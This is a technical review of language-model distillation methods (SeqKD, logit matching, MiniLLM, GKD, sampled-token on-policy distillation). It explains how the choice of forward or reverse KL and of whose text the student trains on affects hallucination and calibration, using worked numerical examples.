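# Forward KL, Reverse KL and On-Policy Distillation: Effects on Student Hallucination

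## Distillation, hallucination and two kinds of uncertainty

Knowledge distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and developers distil because a small model that behaves like a large one costs less to run. The larger model has usually also absorbed more facts, so the student trains on answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. A student that learns to produce such answers may also produce unsupported answers elsewhere, in the same confident tone. Researchers call this hallucination. How much of it distillation causes may depend on whether the student trains on the teacher's text or its own, and on how the training objective measures the distance between the two models. The common methods (fine-tuning on teacher-written answers, matching the teacher's token probabilities, MiniLLM, and generalized knowledge distillation,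 or GKD) differ in both respects.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, given the text so far, then picking one, appending it and repeating. Ordinary training uses a "hard label" as the target, with probability 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Distillation can instead use the teacher's whole distribution, a "soft label". In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue that hard labels make models overconfident and that soft labels carry useful uncertainty. In their example, a text begins "The student did well in" and the next word is "physics". The hard label gives every other word probability 0, while a teacher's soft label leaves some probability on "maths" or "arts". This uncertainty is mostly about wording, since several continuations would do. A model can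 also be uncertain about a fact, where only one continuation is true, but both kinds of uncertainty look the same in a list of token probabilities.

### Kinds of hallucination

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term "hallucination" first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is true. Chatbots often answer without a source document, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) divides hallucinations into two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the model's own earlier statements.

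Google was founded in 1998, so if a model answers "2001" from memory, that answer is a factuality hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the user supplies a document that gives the year as 2001 and the model answers "1998", which is true but unfaithful to the document. Gaps in the student's knowledge directly affect factuality, but they affect faithfulness much less because a model that summarizes an article has the facts in its input. Evidence about one kind of error therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

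Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose using "hallucination" only for confident errors. By their definition, a student that wrongly answers "possibly 2001, but I'm not sure" has made a mistake but has not hallucinated. They add that hedging every answer equally would not help, because the reader could not tell which answers were more likely to be right.

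### Why copying a better-informed speaker teaches guessing

The best-known argument that imitation causes hallucination comes from a lecture that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at Berkeley on April 19, 2023. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* includes the recording, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the reasoning. Schulman pictures a pre-trained network as containing something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching a function that reads answers off the graph. A training example might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". If the network already stores that fact, the example teaches it to retrieve and report what it stores. If not, the example teaches it to produce a plausible title that is not based on any stored fact, even though the answer in the example is correct.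 Schulman predicted that a small network trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more often.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument at greater length. A model trained on an answer it does not know can memorize that one question-and-answer pair, which does little harm or good. If it instead generalizes from the pair, it learns to make things up.

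Several premises are at work here:

- Fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses its facts and adds few new ones.
- Whoever writes the training answers cannot see what the student knows, and so cannot leave out the questions it would fail.
- The student cannot tell which facts it lacks, or it can tell and training never rewards it for saying so.

Plain imitation meets the second half of that last premise because it counts "I don't know" as an error wherever the teacher answered, even if the student doesn't know the answer. Schulman thought that models can often estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question, but that demonstrations fail to teach them when to act on the estimate. He proposed including examples of hedging, then using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, to teach it when to hedge. Yona and colleagues are less optimistic about how well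 models can make this estimate. In the studies they reviewed, a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one only about 70 to 85% of the time on realistic factual questions, where chance would give 50%.

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) gives an earlier and more general version of this argument. A human expert who knows the relevant facts rarely asks for them, so a model that imitates the expert will ask just as rarely, even when it lacks those facts. It then fills in the missing facts by sampling from its prior beliefs and proceeds as if it had observed them.

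*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records omit what the expert knew. The model correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being the expert's choice and, once the expert has chosen, predicts the prize with probability 1. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random and still predicts the prize with probability 1, because every choice in its data led to a prize. The correct probability is 1/2. The model's uncertainty is therefore accurate when it chooses but disappears immediately afterwards. Similarly, a student model may be uncertain between two names, write one of them, and then continue with a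 fluent paragraph that assumes the name was right.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, offer early evidence from actual distillation. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's replies to a broad mix of requests. The share of replies in an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%, which matched ChatGPT. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the factual questions in Natural Questions fell from 20 to 15. That fits Schulman's prediction, although the score doesn't count hallucinations, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style of the training data lowered it. When they trained the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling the test, it scored 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT, so imitation evidently can improve factual answers when the data target the task.

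Readers raised two objections in the comments under Goldberg's post. The first was that developers usually fine-tune all of a network's weights, so training on an unknown fact might simply teach the fact. Fine-tuning experiments on unknown facts test this directly. For on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own text, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found that facts pass to the student far less readily than skills do. The second objection cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models after supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base models and the models after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only at the largest model size. The InstructGPT figure also counted inventions in tasks such as summarization, where the answer should come from the supplied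 text, so it concerns faithfulness, while Schulman's argument is about facts the model has to supply from memory.

### Entropy, calibration and abstention

Suppose a student model has learned that 70 of a hundred minor painters were born in Paris and 30 in Lyon, but not which painters were born in which city. The teacher gives each painter's correct birthplace probability 0.99.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p(x), it equals −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measured in nats. The teacher's distribution over the two cities, 0.99 and 0.01, has an entropy of 0.06. A student that assigns them 0.70 and 0.30 has an entropy of 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options.

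Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A student that answers "Paris" for every painter with confidence 0.70 is perfectly calibrated if it is right 70% of the time. But its confidence can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because it is the same for all of them. Yona and colleagues call the ability to make this distinction discrimination and treat it as a separate requirement.

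Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on miscalibration. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If the student answers "Paris" a hundred times with confidence 0.99, its ECE is |0.70 − 0.99| = 0.29. If we add a hundred easier questions that it answers with confidence 0.80 and gets right 80% of the time, the ECE drops to 0.145, though the student is just as overconfident about painters as before. Real gaps can be larger. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B write down its confidence on science questions. Before any distillation, its average confidence was 89.7% and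 its accuracy was 31.0%, for an ECE of 0.587.

Whether a model should abstain, meaning decline to answer, depends on how its answers are scored. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule with an adjustable threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 85%. The student in the painter example has a 70% chance, so it would lose 0.15 per question on average by answering and should abstain. If a test gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

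### Forward and reverse KL

Most distillation objectives that use the teacher's probabilities minimize a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions. With P for the teacher's next-token distribution and Q for the student's:

Forward KL: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

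Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution and penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher finds likely. Reverse KL averages over the student's distribution and penalizes it for giving probability to tokens the teacher finds unlikely. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, a teacher might assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while a narrow student assigns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

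Forward: 0.50 ln(0.50/0.98) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.91 + 0 = 1.57

Reverse: 0.98 ln(0.98/0.50) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.49) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01) = 0.66 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.62

The student has all but dropped token B. In the forward sum that omission carries the teacher's weight of 0.49 and dominates the total. In the reverse sum it carries the student's own weight of 0.01 and hardly registers. A broad student, which spreads its probability almost evenly, gets the opposite treatment:

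| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Broad student | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

The broad student is closer to the teacher by forward KL, and the narrow student is closer by reverse KL. The standard terms are mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL, as used in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026). Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so in principle the choice between them matters only when the student doesn't.

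Which student hallucinates more depends on what the tokens mean. If A and B are two acceptable wordings and C is a falsehood, the broad student states the falsehood a third of the time and the narrow one almost never does. But if A and B are competing answers and the teacher's probability is split between them, the narrow student states one as though it were certain.

Both formulas compare the models at one point in a text, so training also needs a source for the preceding text. A student trained only on the teacher's text or a fixed dataset never practises continuing its own text, which it has to do in use. A small early mistake can then leave it with preceding text unlike any in its training, where further mistakes are more likely. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and it is the usual reason given for on-policy training. In the prize-or-frog problem, by contrast, the model has seen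 both boxes opened many times and goes wrong because the records omit what the expert knew.

### Whose uncertainty should the student have?

When papers describe a method as preserving uncertainty, they can mean either that the student reproduces the teacher's uncertainty or that it expresses the uncertainty its own knowledge warrants. These aims coincide for facts that both models know, but they conflict for the painters, because the teacher's certainty is 0.99 while the student's knowledge warrants only 0.70 for Paris. A student that copies the teacher's certainty without knowing the fact says "Paris" with 0.99 certainty and is wrong 30% of the time.

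Jin and colleagues pursue the first aim. They want the student to spread its probability over several continuations of a mathematical argument where the teacher does, which makes sense when the spread reflects several valid paths. Zhang and colleagues pursue the second. Their target is the probability that an answer sampled from the student, given only the question, is correct, which they can estimate from the share of correct answers in a sample. Their teacher is the same model with extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution. They prove that if this material carries information about correctness, no function of the question alone can equal the teacher's success rate. A larger teacher keeps its extra facts in its weights rather than in a prompt, but its confidence similarly depends on information the student lacks.

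The choice of divergence affects which aim the student comes closer to. Suppose the student cannot tell the painters apart, must give one distribution for all of them, and trains to the optimum. Under forward KL, it learns the plain average of the teacher's distributions, which gives Paris a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, almost exactly the warranted figure. Under reverse KL, it averages the teacher's log-odds instead. These are +4.6 for the 70 Parisians and −4.6 for the 30 from Lyon, and their average of 1.84 converts to a probability of 0.86. This is just above the 0.85 threshold, so the student answers when it should abstain. If the teacher's certainty were 0.999 instead, the student's probability would rise to 0.94, although the student would know no more about the painters.

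The calculation is an idealization, since real students memorize some facts and half-learn others, and it does not show that forward KL avoids hallucination. The well-calibrated 0.696 is in the token probabilities, but the reader sees only the name of a city in the teacher's declarative style. If the student samples from its distribution, about 42 of those hundred statements are false, and none is hedged, because the teacher had no reason to hedge.

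The opposite mismatch is also possible. Goldberg points out that a student may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the teacher abstained on them.

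## How the four objectives train a student

All four methods move the student's next-token predictions closer to the teacher's. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, put the two choices that separate them, whose text and which divergence, into one formula:

L = E_x E_{y∼p} [ Σ_t D(P_t, Q_t) ]

E is an average, x is a prompt and y is an answer to it. P_t and Q_t are the teacher's and the student's distributions over the token at position t, given the prompt and the answer so far. D is the divergence, and p is the source of the answers. Training is on-policy if the student generates the answers and off-policy otherwise. A developer can choose D and p independently, for example by training on the student's text with forward KL or on the teacher's text with reverse KL.

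The two choices become entangled when a method starts from a divergence between distributions over whole answers. Such a divergence splits into a sum over tokens, but the average then has to run over answers from one particular model:

Reverse KL over answers = E_{y∼Q} Σ_t KL(Q_t‖P_t)

Forward KL over answers = E_{y∼P} Σ_t KL(P_t‖Q_t)

Sequence-level reverse KL therefore requires text generated by the student, and sequence-level forward KL requires text from the teacher. MiniLLM starts from sequence-level reverse KL and sequence-level distillation (SeqKD) starts from sequence-level forward KL, so an experiment that compares them changes both the divergence and the source of the text. GKD starts from a token-level divergence, which lets an experiment vary each one separately.

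| Method | Text the student trains on | Divergence | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Teacher's answers | Forward KL over whole answers, approximated | Text only |
| Logit matching | A fixed dataset or the teacher's answers | Usually forward KL per token | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| MiniLLM | Answers from a mixture, 80% student and 20% teacher | Reverse KL over whole answers | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
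| GKD | Student's answers, a fixed dataset, or both | Forward KL, reverse KL or a blend, per token | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Sampled-token distillation | Student's answers | Reverse KL per token, estimated | The probability of each token the student wrote |

The last row is a cheaper form of on-policy distillation that has become common since 2025.

### Sequence-level distillation

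Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a small translation model to imitate a large one's whole sentences. The loss they had in mind was

L = −Σ_y P(y|x) log Q(y|x)

where the sum runs over every possible translation y of the sentence x. The number of possible translations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute this sum. Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's whole distribution with a single sentence, the most probable one they could find, and the loss became −log Q(ŷ|x) for that sentence ŷ. In practice, a developer runs the teacher over the training inputs, saves its outputs and fine-tunes the student on them in the ordinary way. The student needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, which is why developers can use this method with a commercial chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation of ChatGPT was of this kind.

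To find a probable sentence, Kim and Rush used beam search, which keeps the few best partial sentences at each step (five in their experiments) and returns the best complete one. Greedy decoding is the simplest case and keeps only the most probable token at each step. Both discard information about how the teacher distributes probability across possible answers. Suppose a teacher gives a painting's date as 1871 with probability 0.6 and as 1873 with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding writes "1871" every time, so "1873" never appears in the training data and the student learns to write "1871" with probability near 1. If the developer samples from the teacher instead, "1873" appears in about four answers out of ten, and over many samples the student's target averages out to the teacher's distribution. Kim and Rush mention sampling as an alternative, but found that the single best sentence worked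 well. Sampling only once per question helps less, because a student that memorizes the one answer it trained on still gives that answer a probability near 1.

Kim and Rush measured how much spread SeqKD removes in English-to-German translation. The teacher's greedy output held on average 1.3% of its total probability. The figure was 0.9% for a student trained on human translations, 1.0% for one that also matched the teacher's token probabilities, and 16.9% for the SeqKD student. The SeqKD student's perplexity on human translations, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among at each step, rose from 8.2 to 22.7, so it gave much less probability to correct translations worded differently from its own. The teacher's 1.3% is high for one sentence among astronomically many, but even the five best sentences from the beam held only 2.8% of its probability. *A Survey of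 On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) nevertheless justifies SeqKD's approximation by describing the teacher's distribution as sharply peaked around its best answer.

The narrow student still translated better. With greedy decoding, it scored 18.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, while the student trained on human translations scored 14.7. Kim and Rush suggest that a small model does better by modelling the region around the teacher's best translation than by spreading its limited capacity over all the teacher's translations. Discarding the rest does little harm in translation, where they are mostly rewordings, but it does more harm when the discarded answers are rival dates for a painting.

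### Logit matching

Logit matching keeps the teacher's doubt at each token. For every position in a fixed text, the student trains on the teacher's full distribution over the vocabulary:

L = −Σ_t Σ_v P_t(v) log Q_t(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. This loss equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, and since the teacher does not change during training, minimizing one minimizes the other. The gradient is simple. As Song and Zheng show, the gradient on each token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is the student's probability minus the teacher's.

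In the painting example, a student might give 1871 a probability of 0.9 and 1873 a probability of 0.1. The teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4, so the gradients are +0.3 and −0.3, and training lowers the score for 1871 and raises the score for 1873. If the target were instead the hard label "1871", the gradients would be −0.1 and +0.1, and training would make the student even more certain of 1871.

Developers often adjust the targets with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. Kim and Rush tried 1, 1.5 and 2, and found that 1 worked best. They also split the loss evenly between the teacher's probabilities and hard labels from the human translations. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the same split for its logit-matching baseline. The "KD" results in both papers therefore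 reflect soft and hard labels together, and they probably understate how much uncertainty pure logit matching would preserve.

Logit matching requires the teacher's probabilities, so it can't be used with most commercial models, and it doesn't reduce exposure bias. Song and Zheng give the standard worst-case bound from imitation learning. If a student errs at a rate of ε per token on the teacher's text, its total error over an answer of T tokens can grow in proportion to εT². Training on the student's own text can reduce this to εT. They caution that the εT bound assumes the teacher gives good guidance after any text. If the student has already written something badly wrong, the teacher's next-token distribution may be unreliable.

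### MiniLLM

Gu and colleagues replaced forward KL with reverse KL over whole answers:

L = E_{y∼Q} [ log Q(y|x) − log P(y|x) ]

Reverse KL is mode-seeking, which is meant to make a small student concentrate on answers to which the teacher assigns high probability instead of covering everything the teacher might write.

The average runs over the student's own answers, so each update to the weights also changes which answers enter the average. Policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, handles this. The student writes an answer, and every token in it receives a return, which adds up the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities from that token to the end:

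R_t = Σ_{t'=t}^{T} log [ P(y_t') / Q(y_t') ]

A term is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if the teacher gives it a lower one. The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −E_{y∼Q} Σ_t (R_t − 1) ∇log Q(y_t)

so training makes tokens with high returns more likely and tokens with low returns less likely. (The −1 cancels out on average.) Because the return runs to the end of the answer, each token also answers for what follows it. If a student writes that a painter was born in Lyon and adds details about a Lyon childhood that the teacher finds improbable, the penalties for those details count against the word "Lyon" as well.

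In this plain form the method trained badly, and Gu and colleagues added three fixes.

**Single-step decomposition** splits the return into the term for the current token and the sum of later terms. Summing over the whole vocabulary gives the exact average of the current term, so only the later terms depend on which tokens the student sampled. This makes the gradient less noisy.

**Teacher-mixed sampling.** Small students produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that received high scores. To keep such text out of the training data, Gu and colleagues sampled each token from a blend of the two models, 0.2·P + 0.8·Q. Blending distorts the average because the answers no longer come from the student alone. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of student to blended probability for every token so far, but that product varies greatly in a long answer. They used only the current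 token's ratio, which varies less but makes the correction approximate.

**Length normalization.** The log-ratios are negative on average, so a long answer tends to get a lower total than a short one. At −0.1 per token, an answer of 100 tokens scores −10 and one of 5 tokens scores −0.5. Students trained on the plain return learned to produce very short or empty responses. Dividing the sum of later terms by the number of tokens it covers removes most of the advantage of short answers.

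Gu and colleagues tested the fixes by removing one at a time while distilling a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 125 million. They scored the results with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| All three fixes | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| Without single-step decomposition | 27.0 | 23.7 |
| Without teacher-mixed sampling | 22.3 | 20.4 |
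| Without length normalization | 17.4 | 14.7 |

Without length normalization or teacher mixing, the reverse KL still fell during training, but the students soon produced repeated, short or meaningless strings. The paper gives examples from larger LLaMA models trained without teacher mixing. When one was asked which words could replace the asterisk in "we * to know", it output "We to know". When it was asked to list the attributes of a Samsung solid-state drive from its product title, it copied most of the title and changed the part number to one that wasn't in the title.

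Repetitive strings can score well because reverse KL rewards agreement with the teacher. After a phrase has repeated a few times, almost any language model predicts another repetition with near certainty, so the student's and teacher's probabilities nearly match and the log-ratios are close to zero. A low reverse KL on a student's own text is therefore weak evidence that the text is good, let alone true.

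In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on about 12,500 human-written instructions and responses. They then ran 5,000 steps of reverse-KL training, adding a next-token loss on general text throughout to preserve the model's other abilities. MiniLLM outscored SeqKD and logit matching in almost all of their comparisons, and they also report that it was better calibrated. But it differs from the logit-matching baseline in its training text, its divergence, its credit for later tokens and its extra loss on general text, so these comparisons can't show that reverse KL alone caused the gains.

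### GKD

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, made the source of the text and the divergence into two separate settings. The first is the student-data fraction λ, between 0 and 1. Each training step of GKD then works as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it is at most λ, take a batch of prompts and let the student write the answers. Otherwise, take prompts and answers from a fixed dataset.
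3. Run both models over those answers and compute the chosen divergence between their next-token distributions at every position.
4. Average over the positions and update the student, treating the answers as fixed text.

As a formula, with D(y) for the average divergence along an answer y:

L = (1 − λ) E_{y∼dataset} [D(y)] + λ E_{y∼Q} [D(y)]

λ is the fraction of training data that the student generates, so at λ = 1 the student trains only on its own answers. With λ = 0 and forward KL, the method is logit matching. In tests on grade-school arithmetic problems, accuracy generally rose with λ once the student generated at least a quarter of the data. Generating the answers roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

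The divergence can be forward KL, reverse KL or the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with a mixture M of the two:

JSD(β) = β KL(P‖M) + (1 − β) KL(Q‖M), where M = βP + (1 − β)Q

Its gradients behave like those of forward KL when β is near 0 and like those of reverse KL when β is near 1. The convention is easy to get backwards. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) uses the same formula for logit matching on fixed text with β = 0.25 and describes the mixture as 75% teacher, but the formula as printed makes it 25% teacher.

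Agarwal and colleagues defined on-policy distillation with forward KL and used it for much of their work, although readers often take the term to mean reverse KL. Their main comparison used forward KL for summarization and arithmetic, and JSD(0.1), which is close to forward KL, for translation. On summarization and arithmetic, the logit-matching baseline also used forward KL, so it differed from on-policy GKD only in the training text. Across all baselines and student sizes, on-policy training improved the starting student about twice as much as the baselines did on both tasks. Another arithmetic experiment compared on-policy training under forward KL with fixed-text training under reverse KL, so it can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the divergence.

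Other experiments held the text constant and varied the divergence. For instruction tuning, where the student trains on a wide range of tasks, on-policy training with reverse KL did much better than with forward KL. For summarization, the divergence made little difference when the student decoded greedily, but when it sampled at temperature 1, reverse KL and JSD(0.9) scored best and forward KL did poorly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best divergence depends on the task. These scores measure overlap with reference summaries and accuracy on benchmarks, so they do not directly show which divergence produces fewer unsupported statements.

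Agarwal and colleagues set the teacher's temperature to 0.1 during training for the arithmetic experiments and for the summarization results obtained by sampling at temperature 1. At that setting, teacher probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two options become 0.983 and 0.017. A student that matches those targets perfectly will be much more certain than the original teacher. These runs are therefore poor evidence on whether GKD preserves the teacher's uncertainty, whichever divergence they used.

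### What GKD leaves out of the gradient

When the student writes its own answers, changing its weights changes both its predictions after each partial answer and which partial answers it writes. GKD's gradient includes only the first effect. MiniLLM's includes both, since each token's return also depends on the tokens that follow. Zucchet and Linderman show that if GKD uses reverse KL on the student's text, it has the same objective as the basic version of MiniLLM, and only the gradient differs. In reinforcement learning terms, GKD sets the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to 0, and the full gradient sets it to 1.

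Agarwal and colleagues left out the second effect for stability and speed. Estimating it requires whole sampled answers and produces very noisy gradients, which made MiniLLM's fixes necessary. The theoretical drawback of leaving it out is that the truncated updates do not in general follow the gradient of any well-defined objective.

The omission can also affect which claims a student attempts. The student in the earlier example cannot tell the Parisian painters from those born in Lyon. Suppose the teacher opens half of its biographies with the birthplace and half with the painter's style, and the student can describe styles as well as the teacher can. After "was born in", the student minimizes reverse KL by giving Paris a probability of 0.86, which leaves an average divergence of 1.24 nats per painter. GKD applies this divergence only to the prediction of the city name. The student therefore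 matches the teacher's choice of openings and begins half of its biographies with a birthplace it doesn't know.

The full gradient also accounts for how the opening affects the loss on later tokens. At the optimum, each opening's probability is proportional to the teacher's probability multiplied by e^(−later loss). That gives 0.5 × e^(−1.24) = 0.145 for birthplaces and 0.5 for style. Rescaled to sum to 1, these values mean that the student opens with a birthplace 22% of the time instead of 50%, so training has made it less likely to raise a subject it has little information about.

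This is an idealized calculation for the plain sequence-level objective, and length normalization would weaken the effect. None of the runs in Gu and colleagues' ablation removes the penalty for later tokens, so they don't show how large the effect is in practice. A student that gains by avoiding text where it disagrees with the teacher can avoid hard facts, but it can also start repeating itself. Zucchet and Linderman connect this incentive to MiniLLM's degenerate outputs.

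### Scoring only the sampled token

Computing a divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position is expensive. *KL for a KL* (2026) puts the vocabulary of the Qwen3 models at about 150,000 tokens. A cheaper method asks the teacher for one number per position, the probability of the token that the student actually wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article with code, made this version widely known. The student writes an answer, the teacher processes it in a single pass, and each token receives the score

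A_t = log P(y_t) − log Q(y_t)

A standard reinforcement-learning update then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Thinking Machines Lab also sets the discount factor to 0, as GKD effectively does, and reports that higher values did not improve performance. Zucchet and Linderman stress that using a discount factor of 0 and scoring a single token are independent approximations. The first ignores a token's effect on later text, and the second replaces an exact sum over the vocabulary with a random sample from it.

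The code has to treat the score as a fixed reward. If it differentiates the sampled log-ratio directly, the gradient averages to zero because the calculation leaves out how the student's probabilities affect which token is sampled, and the student learns nothing. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses a loss built on the squared log-ratio, which misestimates the reverse KL but gives the correct gradient on average.

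The three-token example from the background shows what a single sample leaves out. The teacher's probabilities were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for tokens A, B and C, and the narrow student's were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The possible scores are:

| Token the student writes | How often | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | ln(0.50/0.98) = −0.67 |
| B | 1% | ln(0.49/0.01) = +3.89 |
| C | 1% | ln(0.01/0.01) = 0 |

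The average score is −0.62, the negative of the reverse KL. In this sense the estimate is unbiased, as *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) and *OPRD* (2026) both point out. But 98% of the time, the student learns only that its probability for A is too high. It learns nothing about where the rest of the teacher's probability lies, which could be on a single rival answer or on dozens of harmless rewordings. The large score that would raise B's probability arrives about once in a hundred visits to this position, and would almost never arrive if the student's probability for B were one in a million.

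Scoring the full vocabulary removes the noise but solves only part of this problem. With exact reverse KL, every visit pushes up B's logit, but the gradient is only 0.045 because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. Under forward KL, the gradient on B's logit is 0.48, about ten times as large. A student that has already dropped a plausible alternative is therefore slow to recover it under any version of reverse KL, and with sampling it also goes through long stretches with no push towards B. Thinking Machines Lab similarly says that fine-tuning with forward KL can give the student new tokens to work with, and reverse KL then selects among the ones it already produces. This is one reason developers usually run on-policy distillation after a round of fine-tuning on written answers. A student that learned to guess during that round starts on-policy distillation with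 the same habit.

The same article gives an example of how the teacher scores the tokens in a wrong answer. The student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalize the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the earlier text. A false birthplace would presumably be scored the same way, with a penalty on the city's name but possibly none on a later sentence that relied on it.

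Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But the teacher also assigned high probability to the repeated strings in Gu and colleagues' experiments, so a low value doesn't guarantee good text. With a discount factor of 0, sampled-token training doesn't reward a student for steering towards text that will be easy to match later, which removes one of the incentives that led MiniLLM's students to produce those strings.

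On-policy distillation is appealing because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher-written examples, which brought it to 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised this to 70%. The lab estimates that the same gain would have taken about 2 million examples with fine-tuning. The lab was replicating a result from Qwen3's developers, who had reached 74.4% with on-policy distillation in 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 67.6% with reinforcement learning in 17,920. The teacher in the lab's run was Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student, so the two models probably knew much the same facts. The result therefore shows that the method transfers mathematical reasoning with little compute, but not what happens when the teacher knows more than the student.

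Researchers disagree about how much the one-token approximation matters. *KL for a KL* reports that its high variance makes training unstable, and *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) warns that the noisy signal can reduce the variety of a student's answers and make the student's entropy collapse early. *OPRD* describes a common compromise, which computes the divergence over only the k tokens the student ranks highest and rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over that set. This reduces the noise but ignores any token outside the student's top k, including one the teacher prefers.

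*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) repeated its experiments with sampled estimates instead of full-vocabulary ones and found the same patterns. It drew an extra token from the student to estimate reverse KL and from the teacher to estimate forward KL, so developers who use sampling can still choose either divergence. In both versions of the experiments, forward KL was much less sensitive than reverse KL to whose text the student trained on.

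## Theory: what happens when the student cannot match the teacher

Gu and colleagues justified MiniLLM with an argument that links forward KL to hallucination, and many later papers repeat it. It applies to a student that cannot match its teacher, and it has five steps:

1. The student is too small to represent the teacher's distribution.
2. Forward KL makes the student spread its probability to cover everything the teacher might say.
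3. A small student can't do this precisely, so some of the probability lands on text that the teacher would almost never produce.
4. That text is false or meaningless, so the student hallucinates.
5. Reverse KL avoids the problem because it lets the student concentrate on a few answers that the teacher finds likely.

Agarwal and colleagues likewise warn that covering the teacher's whole distribution can lead to hallucination, especially when a much smaller student samples its answers. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the warning, and *Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025) chooses reverse KL for this reason, to reduce hallucination in models that work with both images and text. In October 2026, Swift and Psounis described students trained with forward KL as diverse but potentially nonsensical.

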